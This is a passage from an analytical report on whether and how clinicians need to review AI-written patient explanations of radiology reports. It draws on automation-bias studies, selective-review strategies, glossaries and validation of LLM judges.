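If 0.9% of drafts contain a clinically significant error, as in the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues, and reviewers catch 60% of these errors, then 3.6 of every 1,000 explanations would reach patients with such an error (0.9% × 0.4 = 0.36%). The 60% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

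| Catch rate | Clinically significant errors reaching patients, per 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 9.0 |
| 33% (as in the portal message experiment below) | 6.0 |
| 60% (assumed) | 3.6 |
| 90% (assumed) | 0.9 |

Halving the error rate of the drafts would prevent as many errors from reaching patients as raising the share that reviewers catch from 60% to 80%. But reviewers may relax as drafts improve. If the error rate halved and the share caught fell from 60% to 20%, as many errors would reach patients as before.

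The formula also assumes that reviewers add no mistakes. Obvious errors are easier to catch, so the ones reviewers miss are probably subtle, such as leaving out the word "suspicious".

### Why would a clinician approve a wrong draft?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review suggests that fluent, confident LLM text could make the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

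*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that the bias leads people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. A clinician reviewing an explanation of the 8 mm lung nodule could make either mistake. If the draft calls the nodule a "tumour", the clinician can catch the error by comparing that word with the report. An omission, such as leaving out "in 3 months", is harder to notice because every remaining sentence is true. To find it, the clinician has to work out from the report what the patient needs to know, then look for each point in the draft.

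Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, make the same argument about AI summaries of hospital records, that a false statement, unlike an omission, gives the reviewer a claim to verify. Omissions are also common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. By Lin and colleagues' count, the physicians reported 46 omissions and five hallucinations, one of which described a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as "severe".

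### Errors planted in written drafts

Biro and colleagues studied the task most like reviewing an AI explanation. In their simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient portal messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics reported that some of the errors had serious safety implications.

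For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually well-hidden mistake. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. A hospital that surveyed these physicians would have been reassured, even though they had missed most of the errors.

The study is small, and its four drafts with errors can't represent all the errors that LLMs make. Errors also appeared in 22% of its drafts, which seems to be much more often than in AI explanations. Clinicians who rarely see an error might be less alert and catch a smaller share of errors in practice. But they might also read more carefully when the patient is real.

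The planted errors in Biro's study included both false statements and harmful omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught both at roughly the same rate, whereas their own study found that LLM judges are much worse at detecting omissions than false statements. The physicians' results are only weak evidence against the view that omissions are harder for people to catch, because Biro's study included just four faulty drafts.

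*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a small study, had a more encouraging result. One radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could be due to chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds.

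The faulty drafts therefore did no obvious harm, but the study covered only 59 reports and didn't say what share of the errors the readers caught. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company. The readers also had the scan open for every case, whereas a hurried clinician can approve an AI explanation without opening the report.

Human review can work well when mistakes are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking tools, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a catch rate of about 88%. But speech-recognition errors often leave sentences that make no sense, so they are easier to see than LLM errors, which usually read smoothly.

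Training clinicians to be sceptical doesn't seem to be enough. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases.

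After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the physicians' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Experiments on image reading are a looser analogy. A radiologist judging a mammogram has to interpret an ambiguous picture, while a clinician reviewing an AI explanation can compare two texts. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so these experiments may overstate how much clinicians defer to AI explanations.

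In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

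Experience gave readers more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers saw false AI alerts on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI, but in only 23.3% with the false alerts. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI.

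*Automation bias in action*, a British study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), found that the AI's missed cancers harmed readers' accuracy more than its false alarms did. Ten breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%. For the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in eye tracking, readers shifted their gaze slightly less often when viewing the cancers the AI had missed.

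An AI explanation that leaves out a finding could mislead a reviewer in a similar way, because nothing in it would show that something needs attention. Omissions would then be especially dangerous, contrary to the result from portal messages. Settling the question would require a test with explanations of scans.

Clinicians may also be easier to sway about what to do next than about what the scan shows. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested breast imaging residents with misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. This is a concern for AI explanations because LLMs often add their own follow-up advice.

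Some studies found clinicians less deferential to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision after a wrong first reading if that reading came from AI rather than a person. In a lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. The pathologists evidently didn't accept everything the AI reported, despite its low error rate.

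Some of what researchers call automation bias may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A clinician might therefore be as likely to approve a poor draft from a junior colleague as one from an AI.

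### Why edit counts and approval rates reveal little

A hospital can easily count the drafts that clinicians approve without changes, but it can't tell from that count whether the clinicians read them. If 0.9% of drafts contained a clinically significant error, a reviewer who caught every error and changed nothing else would approve 991 of every 1,000 drafts unedited, while a reviewer who read nothing would approve all 1,000. Ordinary style edits would easily hide that difference of nine drafts.

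A high edit count doesn't prove that a clinician reviewed carefully either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that studies of AI-drafted replies commonly measure message length and edit distance, which is how much text the clinician changed. Edit distance is high when a reviewer cuts 25 words of padding but leaves in "probably harmless", and low when a reviewer changes "may want to consider" to "need", even though the second edit may have prevented a missed scan. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* raises a similar objection to text-similarity scores, which rate a whole note without showing what content changed.

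Time logs are somewhat more useful because they can identify approvals that came too quickly for the clinician to have read the whole explanation, such as five seconds for 400 words. A two-minute review time doesn't prove that the clinician read it, since a phone call or other interruption may have taken up most of that time.

To measure the catch rate, a hospital needs to know which drafts were wrong. Collecting 50 clinically significant errors would take about 5,600 ordinary drafts, and someone other than the reviewing clinician would have to find them all. Even then, a measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Planting errors in test drafts is much faster, but the software must prevent those drafts from reaching patients.

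*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's output and the final decision. This record would show how often clinicians abandoned a correct decision after seeing the AI's output, and how often they corrected a wrong one.

### Can a better review screen help?

Researchers have tested several ways of presenting AI output so that clinicians check it more carefully, but mostly for diagnosis and image reading. Few appear to have tested highlighting source sentences or flagging words that express uncertainty in AI explanations.

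One obvious design would link each sentence of the explanation to the part of the report it came from. The nearest evidence comes from dermatology and suggests that source links can backfire. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions alone, then see an LLM's answer with its sources and revise their own if they wished. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, the sources made a large difference:

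| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the LLM's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves whether a source was supportive. Wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been harder to recognise. Links to a radiology report should be safer than links to textbooks and case reports, because the reviewer only has to check whether two sentences agree. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's output easy to check. But links from the draft to the report won't show the reviewer a finding that the draft leaves out.

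A second approach is a forced check, such as making clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it made little difference in a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI suggestions, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered suggestion first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own assessment first, they still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%.

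Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The session with heatmaps always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The software could require reviewers to enter the radiologist's degree of certainty and the recommended next step before it shows them the AI's draft explanation. If this took 15 seconds per draft, reviewing 1,000 explanations would take about four hours longer.

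A randomised trial supports warning clinicians about individual drafts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 physicians on six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other LLMs. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

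The trial tested these cues together, so it can't show which helped. A similar light on an AI explanation could direct clinicians' attention to doubtful drafts, but a green light on a wrong draft might discourage them from checking it.

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR, a tool that shows clinicians important sentences from the notes that an AI summary doesn't cover. It learned from 5,000 past hospital stays which sentences clinicians tend to include in their summaries. In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, clinicians checked the tool's top ten suggestions for each stay. On average, at least one of the two reviewers confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, so a little under half were false alarms. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents on average.

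The study didn't test whether clinicians who see these suggestions correct more summaries. A similar tool for radiology could be simpler, because most radiology reports are short enough for it to highlight every sentence that the explanation doesn't cover. The hospital stays, by contrast, averaged almost 600 sentences of notes.

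## Can review be limited to the results that need it most?

A hospital could probably get most of the benefit of reviewing AI explanations with well under half the work, but only if clinically significant errors cluster in the results it chooses to review. Such clustering is plausible but unproven. The hospital also needs a reliable way to choose which results to review, because nobody will check the other explanations before patients read them.

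The table sets out two ways of choosing and two kinds of explanation that need less checking in the first place.

| Method | Who decides | What a clinician checks | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by result | The radiologist, or software that reads the report | Explanations of indeterminate or suspicious results | Errors in explanations of "normal" reports, including reports sorted wrongly |
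| Triggers | Software that compares the explanation with the report | Explanations the software flags | Errors the software can't recognise, such as the wrong emphasis |
| Approved definitions | Clinicians, in advance | Each definition, once | Confusion about what the report means as a whole |
| Single-concept explanations | An LLM, which picks and explains the concepts | Nothing, or a sample | Unsupported reassurance, and concepts the LLM passes over |

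### Sorting by result

One way to limit review is for the portal to show explanations of normal reports immediately and hold explanations of indeterminate or suspicious ones for a clinician. Breast imaging would be the easiest place to start because every US mammography report already states a BI-RADS category, and the earlier work that Magni and colleagues cite found LLMs most reliable for categories 1 and 2. The hospital could release explanations for those two categories and hold the rest.

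Most other reports have no such category. When signing the report, the radiologist could tick a box to show whether it is normal. This would take seconds, and the radiologist is the person best placed to judge. Otherwise, software has to work it out from the text.

Some hospitals already use a cruder rule based on the type of test. ESNEFT's *MyChart patient app*, from an NHS trust in the east of England, tells patients that their doctor may see a result before them or at the same time, depending on the test. UTMB's *mychart info*, an undated page from a Texas hospital system, describes releasing all imaging and pathology reports four days after the provider receives them. The federal access rule now generally bars such blanket delays for reports, but a hospital could still delay AI explanations this way. A rule that held explanations of CT scans but not X-rays, for example, would delay thousands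 of explanations of normal CTs while releasing the explanation of a suspicious chest X-ray.

**What sorting could save**

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 reports a day, of which 700 are normal, and that 0.3% of explanations of normal reports contain a clinically significant error, compared with 2.3% for the other 300. These rates are invented, but they average 0.9%, the pooled rate in the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues. There would then be 2.1 errors a day in explanations of normal reports and 6.9 in the rest. The table also assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors and spend two minutes on each explanation.

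| | Explanations reviewed | Clinician hours | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Review only the 300 | 300 | 10 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 33 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Reviewing only the 300 catches 4.1 of the 5.4 errors that reviewing everything would catch, which is about 77% of the benefit for 30% of the work. The 77% is the share of all errors that occur in the reviewed group (6.9 of 9), so it doesn't depend on the 60% catch rate as long as reviewers are equally good at catching errors in both groups.

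Reviewers catch one error for every 2.4 hours of work among the 300, but they need about 18.5 hours to catch one among the normal reports. A hospital could reasonably decide to spend those hours on something else.

The result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If both groups had a rate of 0.9%, reviewing 30% of the explanations would give only 30% of the benefit, no better than picking reports at random. A hospital would have to measure its own rates, because published ones don't separate the two groups.

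Limiting review would probably also save less than 70% of the work, because abnormal reports tend to be longer. If they took three minutes each to review and normal ones took one, reviewing only the 300 abnormal ones would save 44% of the time. But reviewers with fewer explanations to read might read them better. If their catch rate rose from 60% to 78%, reviewing the 300 would prevent as many errors as reviewing everything at 60%.

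### What happens when the sorting is wrong?

For example, a patient has an abdominal CT scan for suspected kidney stones. The impression reads "No kidney stone. No acute abnormality." But in the findings, the radiologist has noted a 6 mm nodule at the base of the right lung and written "consider follow-up chest CT". Software that reads only the impression would class this report as normal. An LLM with the same limitation could then write "Your scan didn't find anything to worry about", and the portal would publish it immediately.

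The ordering clinician still receives the full report and may well notice the nodule. But a patient who has read that explanation has little reason to ask about it, which removes one way to catch an oversight.

In this example, the sorting software and the LLM make the same mistake for the same reason, which greatly affects the calculation. Suppose the software classifies 15 of the 300 abnormal reports as normal.

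| | Errors caught | Share of the benefit of reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| No reports sorted wrongly | 4.1 | 77% |
| 15 sorted wrongly, with the same 2.3% error rate as the rest | 3.9 | 73% |
| 15 sorted wrongly, containing three of the 6.9 errors | 2.3 | 43% |

Sorting loses little of its value if the wrongly sorted reports are otherwise typical, but almost half if their explanations also leave out the important finding.

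A cautious hospital could have the software read the whole report and treat it as normal only if it contains no follow-up recommendation, no measured abnormality and no expression of doubt. This would send more harmless reports to review, and every 100 of them would take about 3.3 hours to check. Using one model to sort the reports and another to explain them might also help, though two LLMs can make the same mistake.

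In the US, holding an explanation for review doesn't delay the report. Even with perfect sorting, patients with normal results would get an instant explanation, while patients with worrying results would have only the report's jargon until a clinician had reviewed theirs. Regular users of the portal might also learn that a missing explanation means bad news. A hospital could reduce these problems by telling every patient how long a clinician's review usually takes and by offering fixed definitions of medical terms in the meantime.

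### Triggers for review

With a trigger, software compares each explanation with the report and sends the explanation to a clinician if something seems to be missing or added. This can catch a bad explanation even when the report is normal.

Paschali and colleagues measured how often LLMs dropped words about severity or location, and suggested triggering a review when such words are missing. Words about certainty are an obvious addition. For the report on an indeterminate 8 mm nodule, the software would check that the explanation conveyed the uncertainty, the location and the three-month follow-up. Numbers and dates are fairly easy to match, but certainty is harder because a good explanation replaces "indeterminate" with something like "this scan can't show whether it is harmless". A search for the exact word would flag nearly every explanation, including the best ones, so the software needs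 a list of acceptable substitutes or an LLM judge.

The software could also flag any next step that the report doesn't contain, since LLMs often invent follow-up advice.

Some misleading explanations would pass both checks. In a study by Sunshine and colleagues, radiologists who rated GPT-4's summaries reported missing information in 5% of ratings, but too much emphasis on minor findings in 12% and too little on significant ones in 18%. One summary called the vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your neck". This description gives the location and isn't strictly false, but a patient wouldn't guess from it that the artery matters. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to downplay or exaggerate abnormalities.

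**Stanford's release rubric**

The most developed trigger so far is a grade of the whole explanation. AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes a scoring guide that a Stanford team led by Bonnie Armstrong published in September 2026. Reviewers grade an explanation from 1 to 3 on clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity. A 1 on anything except verbosity means the hospital shouldn't release the explanation.

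The team had GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 write explanations of deliberately varied quality, then compared reviewers' grades with reference grades set in advance. Across 480 explanations, GPT-5's grades agreed only moderately with the reference (kappa 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Eighty lay participants did about as well (0.43). GPT-5 did better on the most important decision, whether to release the explanation, matching the reference in 88.1% of cases. But Armstrong and colleagues say the rubric needs more training and validation before hospitals use it.

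The 88.1% figure gives equal weight to the mistakes of holding a good explanation, which takes two minutes of a clinician's time, and releasing a bad one, which could harm a patient. The test also used an artificial mix of explanations, whereas in ordinary use nearly all explanations would be acceptable.

Suppose a trigger flags 80% of explanations with a clinically significant error and 12% of the rest. Out of 1,000 explanations, it would flag about seven of the nine with such errors and 119 others. Reviewing all 126 would take 4.2 hours, and at a 60% catch rate the reviewers would stop 4.3 errors. That is slightly more than sorting stopped in the earlier example, in less than half the time.

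The 80% is a guess, however, and may be too high for omissions, which Fox and colleagues found LLM judges much worse at detecting than false statements. Also, about 94% of the flags would be false alarms, and reviewers who find nothing wrong 15 times in a row may not look hard at the sixteenth flag. Showing them which word or sentence caused each flag would make this less likely.

A trigger can also replace the AI's answer with a fixed one, without involving a clinician. Oracle's release notes for its patient portal, *May 2026 (26.04.01)* (2026), describe AI agents that detect messages suggesting a risk of self-harm or suicide and respond with a consistent message directing the patient to help. A hospital could similarly show a paragraph written and agreed on by its clinicians whenever a report says "cannot exclude malignancy". Every patient would get the same paragraph, whether the radiologist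 was seriously concerned or merely cautious.

### Definitions approved in advance

The University of Pennsylvania has gone further and used only text that people wrote beforehand. Its system, PORTER (Patient-Oriented Radiology Reporter), underlines terms in the report on the patient portal. When the patient moves the mouse over a term, a definition appears, sometimes with a picture. The definition of "femur" is "The thigh bone". Radiology faculty, trainees and students wrote the glossary, according to Radiology Business.

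Kahn's *Clinical Evaluation of a Lay-Language Radiology Glossary* describes a glossary of 4,664 concepts. It contains 14,423 terms because each concept can have plurals, synonyms and abbreviations. About 98% of the concepts have definitions at or below an eighth-grade reading level, and 30% have an illustration.

Reviewing the glossary takes less clinician time than reviewing every AI explanation. If a clinician spent two minutes checking each definition, the whole glossary would take about 155 hours. At the same pace, a hospital that reviewed 1,000 AI explanations a day would spend that much time in under five days, and would have to keep reviewing new ones. Definitions need occasional updates, but the work doesn't grow with the number of patients.

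Between September 2021 and May 2022, 69,494 patients used PORTER. About one in six answered a single question on whether the definitions and images made the report easier to read, and 64% of them responded positively. The survey measured perceived understanding, and those who answered may have been unusually enthusiastic. Kahn notes that the link to PORTER usually sat below the report, where it was easy to miss, and didn't work in the portal's phone and tablet versions.

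Hospitals can also buy a similar product. Scanslated, the company whose reports did well in the Vermont trial, adds definitions and diagrams to the radiologist's exact words without summarising or reinterpreting the report, according to Royal Solutions Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The software works on the finished report, so radiologists don't have to do anything. Well-written definitions also avoid the speculation that reviewers had to cut from most of the Gemini summaries in that trial.

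Few families opened the Scanslated version at two US children's hospitals, run by Stanford and Duke. AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension* gives figures for 391,713 examinations between January 2024 and November 2025:

| | Share of examinations |
|---|---|
| Family opened the standard report | 50.5% |
| Family opened the patient-friendly version | 9.0% |
| – after an X-ray | 5.4% |
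| – after an ultrasound scan | 14.2% |
| – after a CT scan | 18.9% |
| – after an MRI scan | 19.7% |

Of the families who answered a survey, 92.6% said the explanations and diagrams improved their understanding. But a safe explanation doesn't help the families who never open it, and some of them may have asked a chatbot instead.

Definitions also leave patients to do the hardest part, which is judging how worried to be. Someone can look up "nodule", "indeterminate" and "malignancy", understand all three, and still not know. A glossary can even mislead when the report rules something out. A patient who reads "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" and looks up "embolism" will learn about a dangerous condition that the radiologist didn't find.

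### One concept at a time

RadGPT, which Herwald and colleagues built at Stanford, falls between a glossary and a full rewrite. It uses GPT-4 to explain concepts from the report's impression and to answer questions a patient might ask about them. Herwald and colleagues envision hyperlinks in the report that would open the explanations, so patients would still see the radiologist's wording.

Researchers tested RadGPT on 30 impressions from CT, MRI and X-ray reports written between 2012 and 2020. It produced 150 concept explanations and 390 question-and-answer pairs, 90 of them about the report as a whole. One radiologist and four radiology residents rated everything, according to Allegretto's *'RadGPT' may help patients understand radiology reports*. The concept explanations averaged 4.8 out of 5, and only 5% averaged less than 4. Answers to questions the LLM generated scored 4.7, and answers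 to questions from a fixed template scored 4.6.

The raters found no answers that patients could misread in a way that would affect their safety or care, according to *'RadGPT' system improves radiology report readability and is ready for 'immediate' use* in Radiology Business. Herwald and colleagues concluded that in the vast majority of cases the material was "ready for immediate use without further human curation".

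The Munich team was more cautious. Yee quotes Prucker and colleagues as saying LLMs can be "effective preprocessing tools provided that expert review mechanisms are maintained".

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the difference in task. In Munich, the LLM rewrote entire CT reports, so it could drop a finding or change its meaning at many points. RadGPT explains terms such as "meniscus" or "degeneration" next to the original text, so it can't delete the radiologist's recommendation. Its answers about the report as a whole are closer to what the Munich team tested, so they warrant more of that team's caution.

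The evidence for RadGPT is also limited because all 540 highly rated texts came from just 30 reports. Finding no harmful answers for 30 reports is consistent with up to about 10% of all reports producing one. Herwald was more guarded in Stanford HAI's account, saying that RadGPT might educate patients directly "after further testing and validation".

Explanations of a single concept can also go beyond the report. In Stanford's knee example, the assurance that the cartilage still works isn't in the quoted finding. It is probably right for most knees, but it is a judgement about this patient that a plain definition of "meniscus" wouldn't include.

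A hospital could combine the two methods by having RadGPT draft explanations of common concepts and radiologists approve them once for reuse. This would make the explanations somewhat less tailored but remove most of the risk that a new error appears for one patient.

### What do patient portals do in 2026?

The large record-system vendors now offer AI that immediately answers patients' questions about their results. In their public descriptions of these tools, the vendors and the hospitals using them don't mention sorting by result or holding uncertain findings for a clinician. Hospitals may have such rules without publishing them.

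Epic, which makes the widely used portal MyChart, unveiled a chatbot called Ask Emmie in March. On 12 May, Reid Health became the second US health system to launch it. Reid Health (2026) suggests that patients ask it "What does this test result mean?" Reid Health employees tried the chatbot first, and patients must turn on a preview setting to use it. Reid Health's *MyReid Patient Portal* lists help with understanding X-ray, CT and MRI results among its functions. In August, Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) announced another customer and promised "immediate, personalized responses" based on the patient's chart.

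Sutter Health's page on its AI tool, Emmie, is the most informative of the hospital pages. All Sutter portal users can use Emmie to find or summarise results, notes and messages that they can already see. Sutter says that Emmie doesn't diagnose or give personalised medical advice, that it can make mistakes, and that patients should talk to their provider before making decisions that could affect their health. Providers won't see the chats, which aren't part of the legal medical record. Patients can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but many wouldn't know if a clear, friendly answer was wrong.

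In TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, Trevor Berceau, a director at Epic, said that using the patient's chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, but he gave no figures. He also said that Epic was still weighing patients' privacy against the benefits of letting clinicians see conversations with its chatbot, Emmie. Privacy is a fair reason not to show a doctor every chat, but a doctor who can't see what Emmie told a patient about a nodule can't correct it unless the patient brings it up.

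Oracle's AI portal became generally available in the US in August. Oracle (2026) says that the portal explains diagnoses, test results and treatment options in plain language, but that guardrails prevent it from giving diagnoses, medical advice or treatment recommendations. A bar marks text written by AI, and the text cites its sources. Those citations could help a patient check an explanation against the report, although they won't show a finding that the AI left out. Pennic (2026) reports in *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* that Atlantic Health added the assistant to MyChart in the same month, and that it offers personalised guidance and same-day virtual primary care.

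A ban on medical advice helps prevent invented follow-up recommendations, but it doesn't keep an explanation from omitting how certain the radiologist was. For example, "The scan found a small spot in your lung" contains no diagnosis or advice, but it leaves out that the spot could be cancer.

Epic also sells the supervised alternative, Art, whose drafts clinicians at Memorial Hermann edit before sending. A hospital that used both products could hold Art's draft about an indeterminate nodule for the ordering clinician while the chatbot, Emmie, answered the same patient's question within seconds. For selective review to work, the hospital would have to apply the same hold to Emmie, perhaps by limiting it to approved definitions and the radiologist's exact recommendation until the clinician had reviewed the draft.

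## What evidence would justify checking less?

A hospital could justify checking less if it measured how often the explanations it plans to stop reviewing contain serious errors, found very few, and kept measuring. An LLM judge can grade every explanation cheaply, but the hospital has to test the judge first. Clinicians can also check a random sample after release, though the sample has to be large to catch rare errors.

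### Can an LLM judge stand in for a clinician?

The judge is prompted to check the explanation against the report for unsupported claims, omissions and changes in certainty, and then to grade it. It doesn't need an expert's model answer, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new report. To validate the judge, physicians independently grade the same explanations, and researchers compare their grades with the judge's.

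Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, did this at Stanford, in a team that overlapped with the one behind the Stanford stress test. Twelve physicians graded 840 texts that LLMs had produced for six tasks. One task was to rewrite 190 radiology impressions for patients, from scans that included chest X-rays, CT, brain MRI and mammograms. The physicians used four grades:

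| Grade | Risk | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | Expert review required |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite the text |

Grades 1 and 2 counted as safe, and grades 3 and 4 as unsafe. To get enough unsafe texts, the team instructed the LLMs to include errors of a randomly chosen severity in about three-quarters of cases. The LLMs didn't always follow this instruction and also made unrequested errors, so the set contains both kinds. Fabricated claims were the most common type of error (45.7%), followed by missing claims (14.0%) and unsupported diagnoses or follow-up advice (12.6%).

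Ten LLMs from 2024 and 2025 then graded the texts. The team also gave some of them extra training on texts that GPT-4o had written with a set amount of damage and then graded. The team kept only the 57% of these examples where the grade closely matched the intended damage. This step needed no physician labels. The table shows four of the judges across all six tasks.

| Judge | Unsafe texts flagged, before training | After | Safe texts passed, before training | After |
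|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 79.2% | 86.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 78.4% | 84.8% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% | 83.9% | 64.3% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 56.0% |

The training helped small open-weight models most. GPT-4o's average score on the four grades rose from 54.5% to 58.7%, the best in the study, but it flagged fewer of the unsafe texts than before. A hospital that chose a judge by its overall score could pick the version that misses more unsafe explanations.

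Suppose a hospital used GPT-4o, without the extra training, to check 1,000 explanations a day, nine of which contain a clinically significant error. It would flag seven or eight of the nine, plus about 138 acceptable explanations, and reviewing the flags would take almost five hours. This is close to the performance assumed for the trigger in the earlier example. Only about one in 19 flags would be correct, compared with nearly nine in ten in the study, where more than half the texts were unsafe. GPT-4o might also miss more errors in the hospital, because natural errors may be subtler than those an LLM plants on request.

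An AI judge can miss serious errors. In one case, a chest X-ray report said there was nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the AI wrote "Suggestive of pneumonia" in its impression. It also placed some calcium deposits in the artery that supplies the lungs, when the report had placed them in the aorta. The physician graded this as high risk. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, graded it as low risk, and the only statement it flagged as an error was correct. After the extra training, it caught both mistakes.

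Simpler software would be a poor substitute for the trained GPT-4o as a grader. On 190 impressions drafted from chest X-ray findings, the trained GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the physicians' grades. The correlation was only 0.26 for ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how much wording two texts share.

### What if the physicians disagree?

Aali and colleagues measured agreement between physicians using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.85 for the four grades overall and 0.87 for the radiology explanations, but only 0.56 for summaries of patients' questions. For the simpler choice between safe and unsafe, it was 0.75.

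These figures come from only the 90 of 840 texts that more than one physician graded. Each task had 15 of them, so the 0.87 rests on 15 explanations. For the other 750, the "right answer" is one physician's opinion. Agreement was much better than in the stress test, where two radiologists barely agreed on what counted as a hallucination. This is probably because texts with errors ranging from none to dangerous are easier to sort than ordinary summaries, most of which are nearly fine. A hospital's own explanations would look more like the ordinary summaries.

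The team treated the majority grade on each of the 90 texts as correct and compared GPT-4o with one randomly chosen physician. GPT-4o was "non-inferior", which here means the team could rule out a score more than five percentage points below the physician's. This is good evidence that an LLM can match a single reader on this mix of texts. It can't show that either finds every error, because errors that the physicians overlook aren't counted.

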